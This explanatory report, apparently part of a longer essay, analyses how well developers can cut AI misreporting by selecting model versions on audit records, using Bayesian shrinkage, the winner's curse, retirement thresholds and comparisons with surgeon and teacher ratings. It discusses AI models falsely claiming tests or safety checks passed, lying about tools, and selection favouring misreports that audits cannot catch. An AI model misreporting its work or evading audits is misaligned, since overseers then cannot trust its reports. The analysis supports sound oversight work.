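The probability of the final event is the product of the shares that pass each step. In an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort writes responses of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), three steps each kept a tenth of the prompts, and about a third of the last set reached that length. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary samples would contain about one such event.

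RareTrap has been tried on two behaviours, overlong responses and endless repetition. Both vary by degree, so the search can gradually move towards prompts that bring the model closer to the behaviour. A false claim that a test has passed is either present or absent, so an auditor would need a grader that scores how close an honest response comes to a misreport. The search would also work only if prompts that lead to near-misses resemble those that lead to real misreports.

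The larger limitation is that the prompts are strings of tokens, not requests from users. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues say their results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". They recommend using one surrogate for all models so that the models are at least compared on the same prompts.

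### Forecasting the worst prompts

An earlier paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour. These probabilities differ between prompts even when no response in the test shows the behaviour, and the highest ones tend to grow predictably with the number of prompts.

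In their model, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, so the factor is 3/4. Two more tenfold increases take the exponent to −2.25 and then −1.69, which predicts a probability of about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. The researchers fit the model to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts the test happens to include.

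Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but it is far too rough to distinguish two versions whose rates differ by a factor of two.

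The forecast also concerns the riskiest prompt in a deployment, while the base rate averages over all prompts, so one version can have a lower base rate than another but do worse on its riskiest prompt. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which would no longer hold if the users or tools changed.

### When provoked tests rank versions wrongly

Stratified audits and importance sampling collect misreports faster than ordinary use would, and known weights correct for the overrepresentation of misreports in the sample. A test built to provoke misreports usually has no such weights, because nobody knows how often its situations arise in use. Jones and colleagues warn that searching for a behaviour can find cases too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

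Eshra and colleagues' results show that the ranking of two models can reverse when the prompts change. When each model faced prompts built from its own vocabulary, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B produced overlong responses 16 times as often as Mistral 7B. When both faced prompts built from the vocabulary of a third model, used as a surrogate, GPT-OSS-20B did so only a fifth as often as Mistral 7B. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both models the same prompts, but this does not make the prompts representative. Two other models, tested on identical prompts, ranked in the same order with each of two surrogates, but the ratio between their rates of endless repetition was 1.2 with one surrogate and 7 with the other.

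The running example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a broken tool, and the better version misreports on half of these tasks and the worse version on a fifth. Broken tools then account for only 0.005 percentage points of the better version's base rate of 0.05%, and 0.002 points of the worse version's 0.1%. The other misreports come from ordinary work, where the better version is more honest. With only 36 broken-tool tests of each version, an auditor would have about an 80% chance of a significant result favouring the worse version, even though it misreports twice as often in use.

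## How strongly can selection on records reduce misreporting?

Suppose a developer chooses among versions whose base rates of misreporting average 0.05% and differ by more than a factor of two in about a third of pairs. One round of choosing by audit records can lower the expected base rate by at most 11% if each version has had 1,000 audits, and by at most 56% if each has had 10,000. These limits assume that audits catch every misreport, raise no false alarms and cover the same kind of work for every version.

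### Choosing before the difference is significant

In the running example, suppose a developer picks the version with fewer misreports and tosses a coin if they tie. The developer will pick the better version about 64% of the time after 1,000 audits of each version, and 90% after 10,000. If the developer always tossed a coin instead, the chosen version's base rate would average 0.075%. Choosing by records lowers that average by about 10% after 1,000 audits and 27% after 10,000. Always choosing the better version would lower it by 33%.

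A developer who waits for a statistically significant difference loses most of this benefit. After 10,000 audits of each version, the difference is significant only about 18% of the time. If the developer follows the record in those cases and chooses at random in the rest, they keep the better version about 59% of the time, which lowers the average base rate by only 6%.

There seems to be little published work on choosing model versions by their records of misreports. The closest evidence is about selecting employees. Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, simulated a school principal who decides which new teachers to keep based on their students' test gains. The *reliability* of a record is the share of the variation between records that comes from real differences rather than chance. In Los Angeles and New York, one year of a teacher's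 results had a reliability of between 30% and 50%. At 40%, dismissing the bottom third of new teachers after one year raised students' average gains by a little over 0.04 standard deviations in the long run. Making the principal wait for two to four years of data before dismissing anyone gave worse results, because weak teachers kept teaching in the meantime.

### The limit for one round

Write μ for the average base rate of the available versions and c for their relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the base rates divided by μ. The variance of the true rates is then μ²c². A recorded rate from n audits adds chance variation of about μ/n, so

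reliability = μ²c² / (μ²c² + μ/n) = nμc² / (1 + nμc²)

To find out what a record implies about a version's base rate, suppose that the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that are always positive and sometimes unusually large. If the count of misreports is Poisson, Bayes' theorem gives a simple answer for a version with k misreports in n audits:

expected base rate = (1/c² + k) / (1/(μc²) + n)

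With μ = 0.05% and c = 0.5, this is (4 + k)/(8,000 + n). The developer treats each version as if it had already produced four misreports in 8,000 audits, then adds its real record. A version with no misreports in 1,000 audits has an expected rate of 4/9,000, or 0.044%. A version with one misreport in 10,000 audits has an expected rate of 5/18,000, or 0.028%, so it is the better choice despite the misreport.

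*Empirical Bayes* ranking makes this kind of adjustment using a spread estimated from the records themselves. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) explains that the method pulls noisy estimates towards the common average, which makes short records less likely to top the list by luck. Drug-safety researchers use a related model to find suspicious patterns in reports of side effects. The version in *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) mixes two gamma distributions, which can accommodate a minority of unusually high rates. A developer might need such a mixture if a few versions had a serious fault that the others lacked.

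No record can be better than a spotless one. Setting k to zero gives

lowest expected base rate = μ / (1 + nμc²)

The largest possible fall, as a share of μ, is therefore nμc²/(1 + nμc²), which is exactly the reliability. How much of it the developer gets depends on the number of versions to choose from:

| Audits of each version | Largest possible fall | Versions with a spotless record | Average fall, best of two | Average fall, best of ten |
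|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 62% | 8% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 4% | 20% | 44% |
| 1 million | 99% | almost none | 27% | 61% |

With 1,000 audits, about 60% of versions have no recorded misreports and tie for first place. Adding candidates then doesn't help, because even a thousand versions would only produce more ties. With a million audits, the records are almost perfectly accurate, and the developer can gain more only by finding better candidates.

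These figures depend heavily on the spread, c, which nobody has measured for misreports. With 10,000 audits, halving c from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the largest possible fall from 56% to 24%, and doubling c to 1 raises it to 83%. Surgeons' records suggest that low reliability is a realistic possibility. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 physicians at 51 hospitals in Illinois. The median reliability of the physicians' records over 30 months was 0.1, close to the 0.11 that 1,000 audits give here.

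### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a formula for the effect of one round of selection:

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the selected parents and the average of their generation, R is the resulting change in the next generation, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents can pass on. When a developer chooses which version to keep, reliability takes the place of heritability. Suppose ten versions have each had 10,000 audits. The average record has five misreports and the best has about one, so S is about four. If reliability is 56%, the chosen version's expected true rate is about 2.8 per 10,000, which is 2.2 below the average.

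Unlike breeding, keeping a version passes on all of its behaviour. But if the developer trains new versions from the chosen one, the gain also depends on how much of its honesty survives the training. Lies about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it isn't safe to assume that most of it will.

Even with perfect inheritance, selection weakens as it lowers the average misreporting rate, because each record then contains fewer misreports and is less reliable. The next table assumes that the developer starts each round with ten new versions and audits each one 10,000 times. The new versions' base rates average the previous winner's expected rate, with the same relative spread of 0.5.

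| Round | Average base rate at the start | Reliability | Fall from choosing the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050% | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.028% | 41% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.018% | 31% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.012% | 24% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.010% | 19% | 19% |

After five rounds, the rate is about 0.0077%, 85% below where it started. With perfect records, it would have fallen by 99%. To restore the reliability of the first round, the developer would now need about 65,000 audits of each version instead of 10,000. Progress would also slow if the new versions were more alike than the old ones.

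### Why the winner's record looks too good

The best of ten records has about one misreport in 10,000 audits, but the expected true rate for the version that produced it is 2.8 in 10,000. A developer who published the record's rate as an estimate of the true rate would understate it by almost two-thirds. This bias is called the *winner's curse*, and it occurs because choosing the best result selects for good luck as well as quality.

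The same thing happens on capability benchmarks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the results of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling this excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that luck had inflated the leading score by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the resampled rankings, and 13 models belonged to a leading group that the data could not separate.

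An inflation of 0.9 points matters little when checking whether a model solves most of the tasks, but for rare misreports, the error can be several times as large as the recorded rate. A developer can avoid this error by choosing the winner on one set of audits and estimating its rate on a fresh set. Xu and colleagues tested their correction in a similar way, ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

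Bad luck in an audit makes whatever the developer does next look more effective than it is. The worst of the ten records has about 11 misreports on average, while the true rate behind it is about 8.3 per 10,000. A second audit of the unchanged version would therefore show about a quarter fewer misreports on average. If the developer had retrained the version between the two audits, the retraining would probably get credit for the drop.

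Goldstein and Spiegelhalter gave this warning about schools and hospitals in *League tables and their limitations* (1996), and also showed how uncertain rankings are. In exam results for 325 schools and colleges, about two-thirds of pairs could not be told apart, even after adjusting for students' earlier results. In New York's tables of heart surgeons, 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year. Critics took this as evidence against the state's method of adjusting for patients' illnesses. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement was inevitable when the people being ranked performed broadly alike.

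More accurate estimates can make rankings less certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter pulled each institution's estimate towards the average, the individual estimates became more accurate, but the ranks became even more uncertain because the estimates were closer together. They concluded that rankings can help to find institutions that deserve a closer look but are not enough to judge any one of them. That is sound advice for an auditor who publishes a league table, but a developer has to choose a version to release, and using an uncertain ranking is still better than choosing at random.

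### Where to set the bar for retirement

A developer may also have to judge versions one at a time, retiring any that reaches a set number of misreports. Suppose a version is equally likely to have the better or the worse base rate from the running example, and an auditor checks 10,000 interactions.

| Retire at | Better version retired | Worse version kept | When this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
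| 5 misreports | 56% | 3% | Keeping the worse version is about 5 to 9 times as costly as retiring the better one |
| 8 misreports | 13% | 22% | The two errors are about equally costly |
| 10 misreports | 3% | 46% | Retiring the better version is about 3.5 to 7 times as costly as keeping the worse one |

Each misreport doubles the odds that this is the worse version, so the best threshold rises by one misreport when the harm from retiring a good version doubles. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level, with the null hypothesis that the version has the better rate, also gives a threshold of ten. A developer who retires versions only when that test is significant acts as though losing a good version were several times as bad as keeping a bad one. That may be right for a version that many customers depend on, but the developer should choose that weighting deliberately.

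Surgeons' records show that a cautious threshold can miss large differences when events are rare. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the published death rates of UK surgeons for six kinds of operation. A typical surgeon's 55 colon cancer operations gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a death rate three times the national one. The official results rated all but one surgeon as acceptable, which did not surprise Harrison and colleagues because the records had so little chance of revealing an outlier. A stricter threshold misses more outliers. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* considers a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year and a test with a 0.1% false-positive risk. The test could identify the surgeon as an outlier only if their death rate exceeded five times the average.

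The best threshold also depends on the replacement. If replacing a version with a random one from the same pool takes no money or effort, the best rule under the gamma model is to retire any version whose recorded rate is above the pool's average, however many audits it has had. With an average base rate of 0.05%, a single misreport in 1,000 audits is enough to retire a version, because it puts the version's expected rate 11% above the average. If switching does take money or effort, the amount determines whether an 11% difference justifies it.

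Staiger and Rockoff's principal faces the same decision, and each replacement lowers performance at first because new teachers do worse in their first year. The optimal policy still dismissed about 80% of new teachers, because a teacher kept by mistake may stay for decades, far longer than a replacement remains a beginner. The best dismissal rate was above 70% even with the reliability of the records cut to 20%. Rothstein (2013), in *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters*, objected that the supply of teachers responds to such policies, so simulations must include the labour market. Part of this objection disappears for AI models, since developers don't have to pay a version more for the risk of retirement. But candidates are expensive to train, and a developer who retired four out of five would have to train five for each one it kept.

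Some responses to a bad record are less drastic than retiring the version. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents with poor reputations tight spending caps and mandatory oversight, and agents with good ones more freedom. A mistake about a version's honesty then does less harm, so an operator can act on weaker evidence. An agent could still protect its score by taking easy, low-risk tasks, which creates the same problem as an unequal deployment mix.

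### Customers, outside auditors and developers

The next table shows the chance of choosing correctly between the two versions in the running example, and the largest possible fall in misreporting for the pool with an average rate of 0.05%.

| Record keeper | Audits of each version | Chance of choosing the better of two | Largest possible fall from one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 300 | 56% | 4% |
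| Outside auditor | 3,000 | 76% | 27% |
| Developer | 1 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

A customer who checks 300 tasks from each version does little better than guessing which is more honest. Many customers keep no record. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agent systems have no lasting memory of past performance.

If 100 customers pooled their records of 300 audits each, the reliability would rise from 4% to 79%, provided that they all used the same definition of a misreport and checked equally carefully. The pooled record should also give the number of audits behind each score, which corresponds to what Gatta and colleagues call the maturity of a reputation.

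Experience with existing registries is discouraging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public system on which AI agents can register and collect feedback. In its first few months, it gathered more than 170,000 agents and about 150,000 feedback records, fewer than one per agent. The study found that scores were not comparable, that a single entry could shift an agent's total, and that nothing tied the feedback to real interactions. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six US cents. A pooled record of misreports would need verified audits to avoid these problems.

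An outside auditor with a few thousand audits has useful but limited evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which is about checking whether researchers understand work done by AI systems, describes a similar limit. Its auditors have a fixed budget for each period, and when failures are rare they need cues about where the risk is highest. For misreports, an automatic flagger can provide these cues. The paper also recommends choosing some audits at random so that auditors can still see trends.

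Only the developer can collect enough audits to make the records nearly perfect. The reduction in misreporting then depends on the candidates. With two candidates it averages 27%, and checking more interactions doesn't increase it. An outsider who wants to benefit from those records has to trust the developer's grader and definition of misreporting, or check a sample.

### Versions that do not stay long enough

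Harrison and colleagues found that for thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where the death rates are 0.08% and 0.07%, a surgeon would probably not operate often enough in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. Both average rates lie between the two misreport rates in the running example. A model version can handle far more cases than a surgeon, but it may be in use for only about nine weeks.

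Time spent auditing a deployed version is also time in which users get no benefit from the choice. Suppose the auditor can check 10,000 interactions of each version over nine weeks, at a steady pace. Let X be the value of nμc² for all 10,000 and x its value when the developer chooses. Averaged over the nine weeks, the largest possible fall in the base rate is

x/(1 + x) × (X − x)/X

The first factor is the fall in the base rate when the developer chooses, and the second is the share of the nine weeks that remains. Their product is largest when x = √(1 + X) − 1. Here X is 1.25, so the best x is 0.5. That corresponds to 4,000 audits, so the developer does best to choose after 25 days. The base rate then falls by at most a third for the remaining 60% of the time, which is an average reduction of at most 20% over the nine weeks. If all 10,000 audits were available on the first day, the limit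 would be 56%.

A developer with a million audits over the same period could choose a version after about five days. It could also avoid the delay by replaying old prompts before release, though errors in the simulation could affect the result. Customers and outside auditors usually have to wait for the release.

### Are undetectable differences too small to matter?

If a difference is too small for an audit to reveal, a single customer facing ordinary misreports has little reason to worry about it. Over 300 tasks, the worse version in the running example produces on average 0.15 more misreports than the better one, so a customer who cannot tell the versions apart would barely notice the consequences of choosing the worse one.

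The argument fails when one person's choice affects many others, because the harm from a difference in misreporting grows with use, while the number of audits needed to find it depends on the rates. If a developer ships the less honest version and it writes a billion responses, users receive about 500,000 more misreports. An outside auditor with 3,000 audits of each version would have had only a 76% chance of correctly telling the developer which version was more honest.

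Severity makes the objection weaker still. Suppose the version with fewer misreports overall also makes more of the worst kind, such as claiming that a safety check has passed when it never ran:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine misreports per million interactions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Severe misreports per million interactions | 20 | 10 |
| Total harm, if a severe misreport is 1,000 times as bad | 20,500 | 11,000 |

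A developer who audits each version 10,000 times and counts all misreports equally would choose version A about 90% of the time, and users would suffer nearly twice the harm. Telling the versions apart by severe misreports alone takes about 2.4 million audits of each.

If the misreports that matter most are also the rarest, selection is therefore weakest against them. For a kind of misreport that occurs once in 100,000 interactions on average, with the same relative spread of 0.5, selection can reduce the rate by at most 2.4% with 10,000 audits and 71% with a million. For a kind that occurs once in 10 million, the limit is 2.4% even with a million audits.

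Harrison and colleagues recommend that hospitals judge surgeons by outcomes that are both common and meaningful, and use rare deaths only to compare units larger than a single surgeon. A developer could likewise use common misreports, such as exaggerations, as a proxy for severe ones. This works only if versions that exaggerate more often also make severe misreports more often. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra had fewer flags than Sol at both low and high severity, which is encouraging, but two versions are too few to establish a correlation.

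### Selection towards misreports the audit cannot see

When detection rates differ between versions, selecting on records favors versions whose misreports are hard to catch as well as versions that are more honest. Suppose base rates and detection rates are unrelated and both follow lognormal distributions with the same relative spread. A version with half the typical recorded rate then has, on average, about 29% fewer misreports than is typical and a detection rate about 29% lower (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). If detection rates had half the spread of base rates, about four-fifths of the recorded improvement, on a logarithmic scale, would be real.

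Repeated selection can also make a good audit less effective. Suppose the average base rate is 0.05% and an audit catches 80% of misreports, so that 0.04% of interactions contain a visible misreport and 0.01% a hidden one. If several rounds of selection cut visible misreports by 80% and leave hidden ones unchanged, the visible rate falls to 0.008% and the true base rate falls to 0.018%, a drop of 64%. The audit now catches only 44% of the remaining misreports. Further selection on the same records can therefore remove less than half of them, even as the visible rate keeps falling. If hidden misreports replace some of the visible ones, the true base rate will fall by less than 64%.

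Developers who reward clean records during training can also unintentionally teach new versions to evade an audit. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) lists optimisation against the evaluation as one of three reasons why reputation systems for AI agents fail. Another is that checks vary in thoroughness, from quick automatic tests to costly expert review. The paper proposes labelling each reputation with the kind of verification behind it, so that a clean record from a superficial check does not count the same as one from an expert review.

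People whose work depends on a record may also change what goes into it. After New York began publishing heart surgeons' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, the reported share of patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite this as an obvious example of manipulation. Recording more illness raises the number of deaths the formula predicts, which makes a surgeon look better.

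A developer can watch for this drift by running a separate audit whose results it never uses to choose or train versions, for example by having people read a random sample of interactions in full. If the recorded rate falls much faster than the rate in that sample, selection is favouring misreports that are harder to detect. The sample needs to be large, because at a true rate of 0.018% people would have to read about 56,000 interactions to find ten misreports.
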